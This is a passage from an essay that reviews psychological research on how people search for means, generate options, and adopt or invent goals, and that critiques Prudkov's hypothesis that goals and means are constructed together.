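That conclusion depends heavily on memory bringing up the right consideration at the right time. Simon acknowledged that programs of the period lacked the large stores of knowledge this would require, so his 1973 account of the architect was a sketch of a theory, not a working model. Pirolli (1992), in *Knowledge and Processes in Design*, still listed finding and reformulating goals among the things designers have to do.

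In Simon's account of search, goals are also less fixed than they were in GPS. He noted that an architect who draws the front of a house first will end up with a different design from one who starts with the floor plan. Both begin with the goal of designing a house for the client, but the more specific goals that shape the result emerge as they work and depend partly on what they did first.

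## How far people search when they plan

Besides the number of possible means, Prudkov cites another reason to reject the search model, which is that people manage ordinary life efficiently but make mistakes on simple problems. His reasoning seems to be that anyone who could plan a day of shopping, cooking and work by searching would find a small puzzle easy. Whether that is true depends on how large people's searches are, which psychologists have found several ways to measure.

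In an early study, published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed unfamiliar chess positions to players ranging from amateurs to grandmasters and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters found better moves, but they didn't look much further ahead than other strong players. They were far better at rebuilding a position from memory after seeing it for a few seconds. Many psychologists concluded that experts win mainly by recognising patterns. But some later studies found that stronger players do search more deeply. De Groot's method may also have missed some of the search, because players can't report thoughts they don't notice.

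### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

Chess is so complicated that psychologists have struggled to predict what an individual player will do. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, far too many for anyone to search.

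The researchers modelled a player as a heuristic search program. The program scores a position by counting useful features, such as lines of pieces that could still become four in a row. It then tries a few moves, scores the resulting positions, and keeps extending the sequence of moves that currently looks best for both sides, dropping moves that score badly. To imitate human error, the program adds random noise to its scores and sometimes leaves out a feature.

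The researchers fitted this model to the moves of 40 people who played against each other. It predicted 41% of the moves that weren't used to fit it, though players often had dozens of empty squares to choose from. Versions without the search did worse. The model also predicted how long people took over their moves, with a correlation of 0.35. In a separate experiment with ten players, the squares included in the model's search correlated with where people looked, at 0.54.

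Planning depth here means the number of moves, by both players, in the best line the program finds. It was usually between four and six. The first six moves of a game allow about 1.4 billion sequences, so a person who looks that far ahead follows only a few of them.

The estimate of four to six moves is probably too high. Players reported looking less far ahead, and the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop. A version of the model that stops sooner gives a lower estimate. The later moves in a planned sequence are also much vaguer than the first few.

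The effect of practice is more certain, because it appeared whichever stopping rule the researchers used. Thirty people played five sessions, and their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. Their ratings rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Among 1,000 people who played the game on their phones, depth grew by about one move per 100 games.

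Stronger players were also better at rebuilding positions from memory, as de Groot's grandmasters were. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that quick recognition lets experts assess more positions in the same time, which would explain why they search more deeply.

Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They searched about 0.6 of a move deeper with 20 seconds than with 5. They didn't play better with the extra time, apparently because they also overlooked more features. Even if Prudkov is right that time pressure doesn't change the kind of thinking people do, that isn't evidence against search, because people in a hurry can search less.

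### Stopping at a large loss

Any searcher who can't examine everything must ignore some branches, which computer scientists call pruning. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied which branches people ignore in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*. Their 46 volunteers used two buttons to move between six boxes on a screen. Each move won or lost them a fixed amount, and they had to plan two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. Eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 sequences.

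Some moves carried a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, depending on the volunteer's group. The largest reward was 140 in every group. The 140 group never needed to take the large loss, because another route was always just as good. The 70 group sometimes did best by taking it to reach the 140 reward that followed. They often did so when they had only three moves to plan, but tended to avoid the loss, and so missed the reward, when the same three moves came at the end of a longer sequence.

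A model that assumed the volunteers examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices. The best model predicted 91%. It assumed that people had some chance of abandoning a sequence at any point, and a separate chance of abandoning it just after a large loss. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the chance was higher after a large loss. People also disliked losses about 1.4 times as much as they liked equal gains, but this didn't account for their tendency to abandon sequences after large losses.

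The volunteers pruned about as readily when it cost them money as when it cost nothing. Huys and colleagues therefore call the reaction Pavlovian, meaning that the loss triggers it automatically, whatever the consequences. They compare it to the way pigeons keep pecking at a light that signals food even when every peck cancels the food. Volunteers with more symptoms of low mood, all within the healthy range, pruned more after losses. This fits the idea that pruning is an emotional reaction, although the researchers had also predicted a link with neuroticism and didn't find one.

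The volunteers also often made a mistake on their last move. One button lost them 20 but usually opened the way to a large reward. With only one move left, they couldn't go on to collect that reward, and the other button would have earned them 20. They still chose the losing button about 40% of the time, apparently because it led to a box they associated with reward.

Both of Prudkov's conventional models describe part of what these volunteers did. They searched possible sequences for one that paid well, as in the search model, but an automatic reaction to loss cut the search short. The hungry woman might likewise think of the supermarket, remember the traffic and drop the idea before she considers the lower prices. The reaction may be innate, but the experiment didn't test this. It could also be learned, since adults have had years to learn that plans which start badly tend to end badly,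 and a 90-minute session gave the volunteers little time to unlearn it.

### Deciding where to look

Other psychologists have found people more flexible. To observe planning, they hid the gains and losses on a map and let people click to reveal them one at a time, with a three-second wait after each click. In their first experiment, 95 people guided a cartoon spider along a three-step route through a web, where each place added or subtracted 5 or 10 points.

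The researchers calculated the best policy for a player who would rather not click. Such a player should look at another place only while the likely improvement in the route is worth the click. People came fairly close to this policy. They investigated the most promising route 82% of the time, compared with 52% for random clicking. On average they earned about five points more than random clicking would have, and less than one point below the maximum possible with the same number of clicks.

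People also changed their method to suit the map. They compared first steps when the large gains and losses were all there, and followed one path to its end before starting another when the large amounts were all at the end. In a version that let them click anywhere, they looked at the final places first if the large amounts were there, much as GPS worked back from its goal. Without a reason to work backwards, they preferred to start from the beginning, even where starting elsewhere would have been just as good.

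This flexibility seems at odds with a reflex that people follow however much worse off it leaves them. The difference may arise because people use cruder rules when they have more to remember. Players in the spider game could see everything they had uncovered, while volunteers in the two-button task had to add up sequences in their heads. Clicking also makes each step of planning a deliberate choice with a visible result, so people may plan better in the spider game than they usually do. Still, people also ration their thinking outside such tasks. Online chess players spend longer on positions where further thought is worth more, according to *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*.

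### An invisible ball in a maze

People don't always compare every possibility, even when there are only four. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (Ramadan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a ball rolls up to an H-shaped maze and disappears. It turns left or right along the crossbar, then up or down to one of four exits. A click sounds when it enters the crossbar, another when it turns up or down, and a third when it reaches the exit. The player can see how long each arm is and must use the two intervals between clicks to work out where the ball went. At the slower of its two speeds, the ball crossed the shortest arm in just under 0.4 seconds and the longest in about 0.9.

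The most accurate method is to compare both intervals with all four routes, but a different method best explained what 47 people did. They used the first interval to choose left or right and the second to choose up or down, which the researchers call a hierarchical strategy. If the second interval fitted neither exit on the chosen side, they sometimes reconsidered the other side, which is counterfactual reasoning. The researchers also tracked the eyes of four other people, who typically looked to one side early on and switched sides more often when their first choice had been wrong.

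The researchers then tested which limits might explain this strategy. When 42 people had to follow four invisible balls at once, they did worse than expected from their sense of timing. Another 43 people were less accurate when they heard the clicks before seeing the maze and so had to rely on memory. Those who did better from memory were also more willing to reconsider a hidden half of the maze when the answer was there. This suggests that people have some idea of how far to trust their memories, although the relationship accounted for only about 18% of the variation between people.

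Finally, the researchers trained neural networks on the maze. Networks that could attend to all four exits used the most accurate method. The networks behaved most like people when they had to attend to one side at a time, their record of the intervals got less reliable whenever they changed sides, and they learned to choose the exit that best fitted this imperfect record.

The networks show only that the strategy suits a mind with human limits. *How Humans Solve Problems* (2025), a post on the Neurologica blog, treats the result as a sign that evolution has found the best strategy available to such a mind, but people might have learned it, as the networks did. The maze is also only indirect evidence about how people search for means, because the players were working out what had already happened, not what to do.

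### How options come to mind

The games and mazes showed people their options, but someone deciding what to cook has thousands of possible dishes and no list. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) distinguishes thinking of options from trying to list everything one could do, such as standing on one's head or buying seven cans of tomatoes rather than eight.

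In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that people keep a rough record of how good each option has been, which brings a few candidates to mind. People then judge those candidates by what they need now.

The researchers separated past value from present value by adapting the devaluation method that Adams and Dickinson had used on rats. They asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was chewy, moist or full of seeds. People had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every dish that had crossed their minds. Most listed between two and four. Of these dishes, 66% were ones they liked more than average, but only 49% were better than average for someone with a sore mouth. Of the dishes people chose, 85% were better than average for a sore mouth. This suggests that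 people thought of dishes mostly according to how much they generally liked them, then chose among those dishes by following the doctor's orders.

In another task, people learned that each month of the year was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet (the best answer is May). The points no longer mattered, but months that had been worth more were still more likely to come to mind, though no more likely to be the final choice. Each extra point raised the odds that someone would think of a month by only 2% or 3%. When the months had lost people points instead, the researchers found no clear effect.

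People also had trouble keeping options they like from coming to mind. Morris and colleagues asked some people which dinner they would most want and others which they would least want. Liked dishes came to mind in the "least want" group over six times as often as disliked dishes did in the "most want" group. People may know more dishes that they like, but a similar experiment with months, which had equal numbers of good and bad options, pointed the same way. The researchers ran that experiment twice and got a statistically significant result only once.

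A simulation shows why this division of labour is useful. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, and assessing one takes 1 unit of time while carrying one out takes 25. With 1,025 units, an agent can act once if it assesses every action first, or 41 times if it relies entirely on past value. If past value is an imperfect guide to the present, the agent gets the most value by assessing between 2 and 12 of the actions that did best before.

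This partly explains how searchers know where to look. People planning an unusual dinner start with dinners that have worked before, so they choose deliberately among options that come from something very like a habit. But this doesn't explain how the inventors of the first flying machine thought of their options, because they had no earlier successes to draw on.

### Efficiency and mistakes

The psychologist Tom Griffiths starts from nearly the same two facts as Prudkov, that people are remarkably capable and that they are known for their errors, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) traces both to limited resources. He estimates that Kasparov could assess perhaps three moves a second when he played Deep Blue, which could assess at least tens of thousands of times as many. A player that slow can compete only by choosing very carefully what to think about. Griffiths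 proposes judging a way of thinking by the expected utility of the action it leads to, minus a penalty for the thinking it takes. By that standard, a method that sometimes goes wrong can be better than one that never does but takes much longer.

A small, guided search should therefore produce the combination Prudkov describes. It works well when past experience is a good guide, as it is for most of an ordinary day, but it fails when experience misleads, even if there are few options. The volunteers who paid 20 to reach a familiar box, for example, had only two buttons to choose from.

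This defence of search needs separate evidence for each limit on memory or attention, just as the behaviourists needed it for each extra drive. Some psychologists have looked for such evidence. Ramadan and colleagues measured each person's sense of timing in a separate maze before comparing strategies, and van Opheusden and colleagues predicted, before testing it, that people would plan further ahead when given more time. Limited calculation also doesn't explain every poor choice. When someone asked Griffiths why people eat too much sugar although they know it's bad for them, he agreed that his theory wasn't meant to cover all such cases.

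Prudkov could accept all these results and still hold that people don't search when they make larger plans. The problems in the experiments have fixed rules and take seconds or minutes, unlike a career. But he would need evidence other than efficient behaviour with occasional simple mistakes, because a limited searcher would produce that too.

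## Goals that people adopt or invent

The players in the planning experiments worked toward goals the experimenters gave them, lining up four pieces on a screen or steering a cartoon spider to the most points, although neither goal had mattered to them an hour earlier. People adopt goals like this all the time, and they also invent their own. Some of their final goals are new if they come to want these things for their own sake, but if they want them only for money, approval or fun, their final goals may still be innate, as the innate-goal model holds.

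### Images that work as rewards

In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) gave people goals they had never had before. In one part of the task, people learned by trial and error which choices tended to win points. In the other, they saw abstract computer-generated images called fractals, one of which was the goal, and a good choice usually produced that image. Each image was new, so nobody could have learned to connect it with anything pleasant.

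Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a simple rule:

*V*(new) = *V*(old) + α × (*R* − *V*(old))

*V* is the value a person expects from a choice, *R* is the reward that follows, and α, between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the reward a person got minus the one they expected. If α is 0.2 and a choice starts with a value of 0, one point (*R* = 1) raises its value to 0.2 and a second raises it to 0.36. A fractal can raise a choice's value in the same way only if the brain treats it as a reward too.

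Brain scans suggested that the goal images produced reward-like signals in circuits that use dopamine, a chemical messenger closely involved in learning from rewards. The signal fell short of statistical significance in one part of the striatum, a reward region deep in the brain, although a whole-brain comparison found no difference between goal images and points.

McDougle and colleagues also looked at executive function, the ability to keep a task in mind and control one's attention and actions. It depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Stronger prefrontal activity while people took in the goal was associated with more reliable reward signals later. An earlier version of the paper, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, reports that people's scores on a separate test were related to how well they learned specifically from goals.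 Executive function may therefore determine what the reward circuits respond to, but this evidence is correlational.

In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins repeated the experiment with a different task. Students had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, such as vegetables or famous monuments. Guessing would give the right answer 33% of the time. Students were right 79% of the time when the reward was points and 65% when a new fractal became the goal on every trial. Another group, whose goal image stayed the same throughout, was right 76% of the time. So people can take up an arbitrary goal almost instantly, but they learn less while doing so.

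Pursuing a newly adopted goal seems to take up working memory, which holds the few things a person can keep in mind at once. In the first experiment of *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026), students learned less as the number of different goal images in a block rose from one to four, even though the screen showed the current goal every time. In another experiment, which used simple shapes as goals, students did better when one rule, such as "the filled-in ones", picked out all the goal images than when they had to consider shape, colour and filling together. Molinaro and Collins think people gradually replace a list of goals with a simple rule that they can apply without effort. Something similar may happen when a person who wants to be healthy ends up wanting to walk 10,000 steps a day.

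People can even pursue something that normally means failure. In *When 0 is good*, Pan, Molinaro and Collins sometimes told people to aim for "+0" instead of "+1", and accuracy fell only from 83% to 77%. But the model that best explained people's choices combined working memory with a habit-like process that makes them more likely to repeat a key press, whatever its result. It did better than models with the reward-learning rule for both goals. So people may have used the feedback mostly as information about which key was right, rather than as a reward.

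An adopted goal doesn't erase ordinary preferences. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) asked people to pick either the best or the worst of several options. An option's fit with the instruction explained choices and brain activity better than its reward value did, but the researchers also found separate signals of reward.

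### A game written as a program

In all these experiments, someone else chose the goal. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent one. Participants explored a virtual child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, then made up a one-player game with a scoring system. The researchers kept 98 games and translated each by hand into a short program that computes a score from a record of what a player did.

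In a slightly simplified version of their notation, a basic throwing game looks like this:

```
1  (preference ball-in-bin
2    (then
3      (once (agent_holds ball))
4      (hold (and (in_motion ball) (not (agent_holds ball))))
5      (once (and (in bin ball) (not (in_motion ball))))))
6  (scoring (count ball-in-bin))
```

Line 1 names something the player can do to score. Line 2 requires the next three conditions to be met in order. First, the player holds the ball (line 3). Then the ball moves for some time while the player isn't holding it (line 4). Finally, the ball lies still in the bin (line 5). Line 6 awards a point each time the whole sequence happens.

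A player who throws ten balls and lands six of them scores 6. Setting a ball down inside the bin scores nothing, because the ball never moves on its own, but standing over the bin and dropping it in does score. Some participants set rules that would prevent this by specifying where the player has to throw from. In one game, the player has to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

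The participants built their games largely from common parts. Davidson and colleagues found 126 different structures in the programs, not counting differences in which objects were used. The five most common structures made up almost half of all uses, and 63 appeared only once. People can therefore invent a very large number of goals from a modest number of parts, much as they can form new sentences from familiar words, and none of those goals has to be innate.

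The researchers then wrote a program that generates new games. It scores each game on 89 features, such as its size and whether any part is redundant, with weights chosen so that people's games score higher than randomly altered copies. It repeatedly changes and recombines games, keeping the best of each kind. When 100 people rated the games, their ratings showed no significant difference between people's games and generated games of the same kinds. Generated games of kinds that no participant had invented were rated about 1.4 points less human-like than people's games on a five-point scale. Some had sensible parts that didn't belong together, such as throwing a golf ball and placing blocks. The raters often disagreed, so the study may have missed small differences.

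The generator produces plausible goals but has no motivation to achieve any of them. So inventing a goal must be different from caring about it, and the programs describe only what people invent. The programs also suit some goals better than others. Davidson and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

### Needless goals

Outside the laboratory, people take on odd goals that nobody gave them. Davidson and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologists Junyi Chu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz. A man called Gareth Wild decided to park in every space in one supermarket's car park, although he could have bought groceries after parking in any free space.

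Children invent goals when they play. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023), a review of research on how people select goals, describes experiments in which children fetched things from around a room. They did it efficiently when an adult simply asked them to, but when the adult asked them to do it playfully, they added unnecessary steps, such as following a pattern on the floor. The extra effort makes sense if their goal was not just to fetch things.

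Needless goals may be useful in the long run. They let children practise setting up and solving problems, and treating something neutral as worth achieving, which adults have to do at school and at work. If natural selection favoured play for this reason, a child who fights an imaginary dragon is acting on an evolved tendency without thinking about practice, just as a couple can want sex without thinking about reproduction. But Molinaro and Collins say researchers still know very little about how inventive goals help people acquire useful skills.

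### When a means becomes an end

In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that a motive can outlive the need that produced it, and he called this functional autonomy. For example, a sailor first goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is rich and lives ashore, but he still longs for the sea. Going to sea was a means of earning a living and has become a goal in itself. But he may instead miss his shipmates or his youth, and the example alone can't rule that out.

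Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, cites a clearer case, a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a signal came before sugar water. The researchers then made the rats averse to the sugar water, as Adams and Dickinson had done with food pellets, but the rats still pressed a lever that produced only the signal. They had apparently come to value the signal for its own sake.

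An older experiment suggests that this independence grows with distance from the original reward. Robert Rescorla taught rats that a signal came before food and that a tone came before the signal. After the food lost its value, the rats stopped responding to the signal but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli thinks a signal can be partly a means and partly an end.

Prudkov suggests that evolution favoured treating means as goals because it makes planning easier. A person who treats money as good in itself doesn't have to work out every time what it will buy, which keeps the search for means small. He holds that other animals' motives stay within their innate drives. A rat that works for a signal of spoiled food is a difficulty for this view, although the signal originally got its value from food.

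The rat experiments don't fully explain Allport's sailor, because acquired rewards tend to fade. Animals gradually stop working for a signal that keeps appearing without anything innately rewarding, although similar learned responses can return in a new place. So a lifelong longing needs something to maintain it. Rigoli notes that people mostly acquire their ethical values when young and keep them as adults. But nobody has shown that abstract values like generosity or respect for tradition develop the same way as a rat's interest in a signal.

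Russian activity theory, a school of psychology that began in the Soviet Union, includes a similar idea. According to *Goal Setting and Behavior Planning for Cognitive Agents* (Panov, 2019), people form some goals by noticing a side effect of what they are doing and connecting it with a motive. Someone who cycles to work to save the bus fare might notice that they are getting fitter, and keep cycling for that reason after their employer offers them a free bus pass. Unlike the sailor's longing, the cyclist's new goal depends on a motive they already had, such as concern for their health, so this version is much easier to reconcile with innate goals.

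### Goals copied from other people

Carruthers holds that other people's choices and praise can make something feel good. Rigoli proposes that people also adopt goals more directly, by working out what someone else wants and coming to want it themselves. His best evidence comes from children aged three to five. At first, giving them a plastic disc for each correct answer didn't improve their performance. After they watched other children receive discs, they did better when they could earn discs too.

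Rigoli concludes that the discs had become ends in themselves. But the children may have guessed that the discs could be exchanged for something, or that adults were pleased with children who got them. To rule out both explanations, researchers could let the children discover that the discs can't be exchanged and that nobody is pleased when they get them, then see whether they still try to earn discs.

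Other evidence that people copy goals is weaker. In one experiment, reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about money, so the story activated an existing goal rather than creating one.

People can also copy a whole pattern of behaviour without much valuing its result. A teenager may apply to university because everyone in the class is applying, and can describe the goal and the steps to it without having asked whether a degree is worth having. If most long-term plans are like this, they require little search and no new final goal, because other people have supplied both the goal and the means. If the teenager's friends dropped out, the teenager's reaction would show how much the degree itself matters.

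### A reward for reaching any goal

People may have a built-in tendency to find it rewarding to reach whatever goal they have set. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people weigh a goal's costs and benefits carefully before they commit to it, but then mainly value progress towards it. This would explain crosswords, car parks and fractals without a separate motive for each.

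Molinaro and Collins's review describes an experiment that fits this theory. People had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. After they chose one, an apparently random disruption moved them closer to the other. They would have finished sooner by switching, but they typically kept going towards their original target. They may have become attached to it, or just found it a nuisance to replan.

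Another possible built-in reward is learning progress, meaning how much a person's performance has recently improved. A juggler who went from 10 catches to 20 this week has made a lot of progress, while one who has been stuck at 200 for a year has made none. Molinaro and Collins report that people tend to choose harder tasks as they get better at easier ones, and often prefer tasks they can learn from over tasks they are sure to succeed at.

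The idea that people seek learning progress could be proved wrong, unlike a drive that theorists add after the fact. It predicts, for example, that people will lose interest in a task once they stop improving, whether they have mastered it or found it impossible. It also helps explain why the man who studies beetles keeps at it for thirty years, which a simple drive for variety couldn't explain. The more he knows about beetles, the more new things he can notice about them, and each success makes a similar goal more attractive.

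Molinaro and Collins admit that this reasoning is circular, because people's goals affect what they find rewarding and those rewards affect which goals they choose next. But this circle could also explain how people's interests diverge. Two children with the same innate criteria might have slightly different early successes, one with a beetle and the other with a piano, and end up with very different lives.

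### Instructions, payment and approval

The experiments show that people can adopt a very wide range of goals. Within seconds, a person can treat a fractal or a zero as success, though no plausible list of innate goals includes either. It is much less clear that anyone wants these things for their own sake.

Payment explains only some of the behaviour. Davidson and colleagues paid participants $10, plus a $2 bonus if their game met the rules. The students in Molinaro and Collins's experiments received course credit for their time, which explains why they took part but doesn't obviously explain why they tried to press the right keys.

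Participants may have tried to reach the outcome because the experimenter asked them to. Rigoli points out that someone who follows instructions in a laboratory may want to feel capable, avoid boredom, be obedient or impress the experimenter. He says research has yet to show that people value an outcome they were told to pursue for itself.

The closest thing to such evidence comes from the students who kept the same goal image throughout. Before the experiment, they liked it about as much as the other image. By the end, they preferred it by 0.65 points on a five-point scale. But they had also seen it more often, because it appeared whenever they were right, and people tend to like what is familiar. Some may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

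A stronger test would devalue approval, as Adams and Dickinson devalued food. After the students learned to get the goal image, the experimenter would tell them that the study was over and that nobody would see what they did next, then leave them with two new keys, one for each image. If they kept choosing the goal image, approval probably wasn't the reason, and neither was a habit of pressing a particular key. Davidson and colleagues could also leave their virtual bedroom open and see who came back to play unpaid.

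Even this couldn't show that people's values are free of every built-in criterion, because an experimenter can take away money and approval but not a general tendency to enjoy reaching goals. The argument from Tooby and colleagues requires at least one built-in criterion anyway, but this tendency would leave people's goals almost entirely open.

The participants who invented games also seem to have had a fair idea of what they could do before they chose a goal. Davidson and colleagues let them explore the bedroom until they had a game ready, and the games suited what they found there. Participants invented games that involved throwing balls and stacking blocks, but none that involved stacking balls.

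## The proposal that goals and means are constructed together

What the game inventors found in the virtual bedroom affected the goals they chose, and Prudkov thinks something similar happens, much faster, in every human action. He hypothesizes that people form a goal and the means to it together, rather than forming the goal first and then looking for a means. If he is right, people can pursue goals they didn't evolve to have and still avoid searching through an enormous number of methods.

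### The two-by-two table

Prudkov argues that the innate-goal model and the search model differ in two separate respects. Goals and means can be innate or arbitrary, which for him means learned or freely formed. They can also form jointly or separately. This gives four kinds of agent:

| | Jointly | Separately |
|---|---|---|
| **Innate** | The innate-goal model | Ruled out |
| **Arbitrary** | Joint construction | The search model |

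He rules out the top right cell, where goals and means are both innate, because nothing would make the two fit each other. An agent in the search model has the same problem, but it can look for different means. An agent in the top right cell can't change either, so an animal born with a desire for nuts and no method except digging for worms would starve.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because natural selection could supply goals and means separately and then eliminate the animals in which they didn't fit. Engineers also build agents whose goals and means are supplied separately. A chess program can't change its goal or the legal moves, but it can search for moves that serve the goal.

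The table also assumes that an agent's goals and means have the same origin. Many people who believe in evolved motives think humans have innate goals and learn most of their means, and the table has no obvious place for such an agent. Prudkov would put it in the top-left cell, because he counts anything an agent learns by innate criteria as part of the innate model. That cell would then contain both a moth that flies at a lamp and a person who has learned to trade shares. So the table shows that joint construction is worth considering, but it doesn't establish by elimination that humans work that way.

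### Minimal construction cost

Some criterion must determine which of the many possible pairs of goal and means a person forms. Prudkov argues that it can concern only the agent's internal workings, because an agent whose criterion was how it fared in the world, such as how much food or pain it got, would fit the innate-goal model. He proposes that the mind forms whichever goal and means require the fewest resources to construct.

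He compares this to the principle of least action in physics. Physicists can calculate a quantity called the action for every path a thrown ball might take, by subtracting the ball's potential energy from its kinetic energy at each moment and adding up the results over the flight. The ball takes the path with the smallest action or, strictly speaking, a path where small changes to the path make almost no difference to the action. Because physicists can calculate the action beforehand, they can predict where the ball will go. Nobody can yet calculate the effort of constructing a goal beforehand, and that effort has no unit of measurement.

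Prudkov does give a formula for an agent made from a neural network. In simplified form, the agent forms the structure Ω that

minimises Λ(Ω) + Ξ(Ω), provided that ζ(Ω) > *T*

Λ is the cost of interactions among the network's elements, and Ξ is the cost of changing its structure. ζ measures coherence, or how well the elements work together. When coherence passes the threshold *T*, the agent has a new goal and a means to it, both spread across the changed network.

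Suppose, with invented numbers, that one structure has an interaction cost of 3, a change cost of 1 and a coherence of 0.8, while another has costs of 4 and 3 and a coherence of 1.2. If the threshold *T* is 1, the agent forms the second structure, at a total cost of 7 rather than 4, because the first isn't coherent enough to direct behaviour. Without the threshold, the agent would usually minimise cost by changing nothing.

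The hypothesis is about how hard an action is to form, not how hard it is to perform. Someone who has looked at a mountain from her hotel window all week may find it very easy to form the plan of climbing it, even if the climb would be hard. *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action* lists evidence that people prefer direct paths, use no more force than they need and offload mentally demanding work. These are preferences among actions that people could already take, so they don't support the hypothesis.

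The hypothesis is also supposed to explain why capable people make simple mistakes. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. On Prudkov's account, people give a wrong answer when it is the easiest one to construct. But if the only evidence that "10 cents" is easier is that people say it, the explanation is circular, like inferring a puzzle drive from the fact that monkeys open puzzles. Researchers would need a separate measure of difficulty, and would have to use it to predict mistakes on puzzles that nobody has tried yet.

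Prudkov cites as direct evidence research showing that the prefrontal cortex doesn't process goals and means separately. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because one part of the brain could process both and still form the goal first.

### How a hungry person comes to think of a shop

In Prudkov's main example, a hungry woman recalls a few of the grocery shops in town, along with the routes to them, their prices and how she feels about them. An unconscious process that she can't control has given her this picture of her situation, which includes both a goal and some means of reaching it. Because she hasn't considered every shop, the picture may leave out the cheapest one.

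If she recalls only one shop, she may go there. As she leaves home, another construction begins, and she notices the things around her that matter for getting there. If she recalls several shops, she has to compare them. Prudkov calls this comparison a secondary process because it takes place within the picture she already has. While comparing, she may find that the picture is useless, perhaps because all the shops are shut, and then she forms a new one.

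Prudkov accepts that people search, but he thinks they do so only after an unconscious process has reduced the world to a few options. This is consistent with how few lines people examined in the planning experiments. Morris and colleagues offer a rival account of how options come to mind, in which people think first of what has been good in the past. The two accounts could predict different things about the hungry woman. Suppose she walks past a mediocre shop every day and once visited an excellent one across town. She should think of the mediocre shop first if construction cost depends on how easily she can recall a shop, but the excellent one has a better chance if past value matters more.

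### The dragon and the skyscraper

Prudkov anticipates the objection that people often know what they want without knowing how to get it. He would like to be a winged dragon that roams between the stars, for example, but has no idea how to become one. He replies that he could form this wish only by first selecting dragons from the infinitely many things he might have thought about. Joint construction only has to produce some action, not the best one, and the alternative may be not acting at all. In his view, someone who thinks there is no method has still picked an unsuitable method.

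*Where do goals come from?* (2014) does not count a sunny day as a goal, because nobody can bring one about by their own actions. By that standard, becoming a dragon is only a wish.

A parent whose child has an undiagnosed illness is a harder case. She has a goal and acts on it every day, but doesn't know what will help. Prudkov could say that her means is to look for a treatment, but that is a search, and her goal came before it. He could also say that she has already chosen a method of sorts by thinking about medicine. But if choosing a subject to think about counts as a means, every goal has a means by definition, and no example could count against his proposal.

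Another objection is that people can reach one goal by several methods. Someone going to the 35th floor of a skyscraper can take the lift. If the power is off, they can use the stairs, and if the stairs have collapsed, they can climb the outside wall with the right equipment. Prudkov replies that these are psychologically very different activities. Anyone can take the lift without thinking, but only someone with a serious reason will walk up, and climbing the wall requires extraordinary will and energy. He thinks each method comes with its own goals. On his account, people can't easily act and watch themselves acting at the same time, so they mostly remember whether they reached the 35th floor and believe they kept one goal throughout.

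He is right that a climber has many goals that a passenger in a lift doesn't, such as finding the next handhold. But suppose the person is going to the 35th floor to meet a friend, who phones to say she is in the lobby. The passenger, the walker and the climber would all turn back. The simplest explanation is that they shared the goal of meeting the friend, and that finding handholds mattered to the climber only while it served that goal.

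Goals combine with new knowledge, which Abel and Ho consider perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour, so someone who learns that the lift is broken can keep the goal and change the plan. Prudkov partly accepts this, because he thinks goals form a hierarchy in which lower levels can change while upper levels stay the same. But then the person keeps the top goal and replaces the means below it, as in the search model.

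### Asking people to break the mechanism

In a 2023 paper, Prudkov and Olga Rodina, a psychologist at Lomonosov Moscow State University, tested the claim that joint construction entirely determines people's actions. They told participants about the mechanism and asked them to violate it by performing an action. Participants could violate it at two levels of the action, and the researchers gave more explicit information about one level than the other. They predicted that participants would violate the mechanism at only one level, because people cannot act without some agreement between the levels. The results matched the prediction.

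But people who follow instructions will tend to do what the instructions make clear and overlook what they don't. This tendency would produce the same result whether or not goals and means form together.

It is also hard to say what result would have counted against the hypothesis. Violations at both levels would have contradicted the prediction. But Prudkov says that even the violations at one level weren't real violations, only special results of joint construction in the unusual conditions of the experiment. He could have said the same about violations at both levels. And if nobody had violated the mechanism at either level, he could have concluded that nobody can, since he holds that people can't control the process.

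In a stricter experiment, researchers would specify beforehand that violations at both levels would refute the hypothesis, explain both levels equally clearly to some participants, and check that they understood. If these participants still broke the mechanism at only one level, unclear instructions couldn't be the reason.

### An agent among 200 objects

In 2025 Prudkov published a computer model to show that goals and means can be constructed together. An agent moves around a field containing 200 objects, 50 each of red, green, blue and yellow. At first, red, green and yellow objects attract it, red most strongly, and blue ones repel it. An object disappears when the agent touches it. Touching a red object makes the agent more likely to avoid red ones, while touching a green object makes it more likely to approach green ones.

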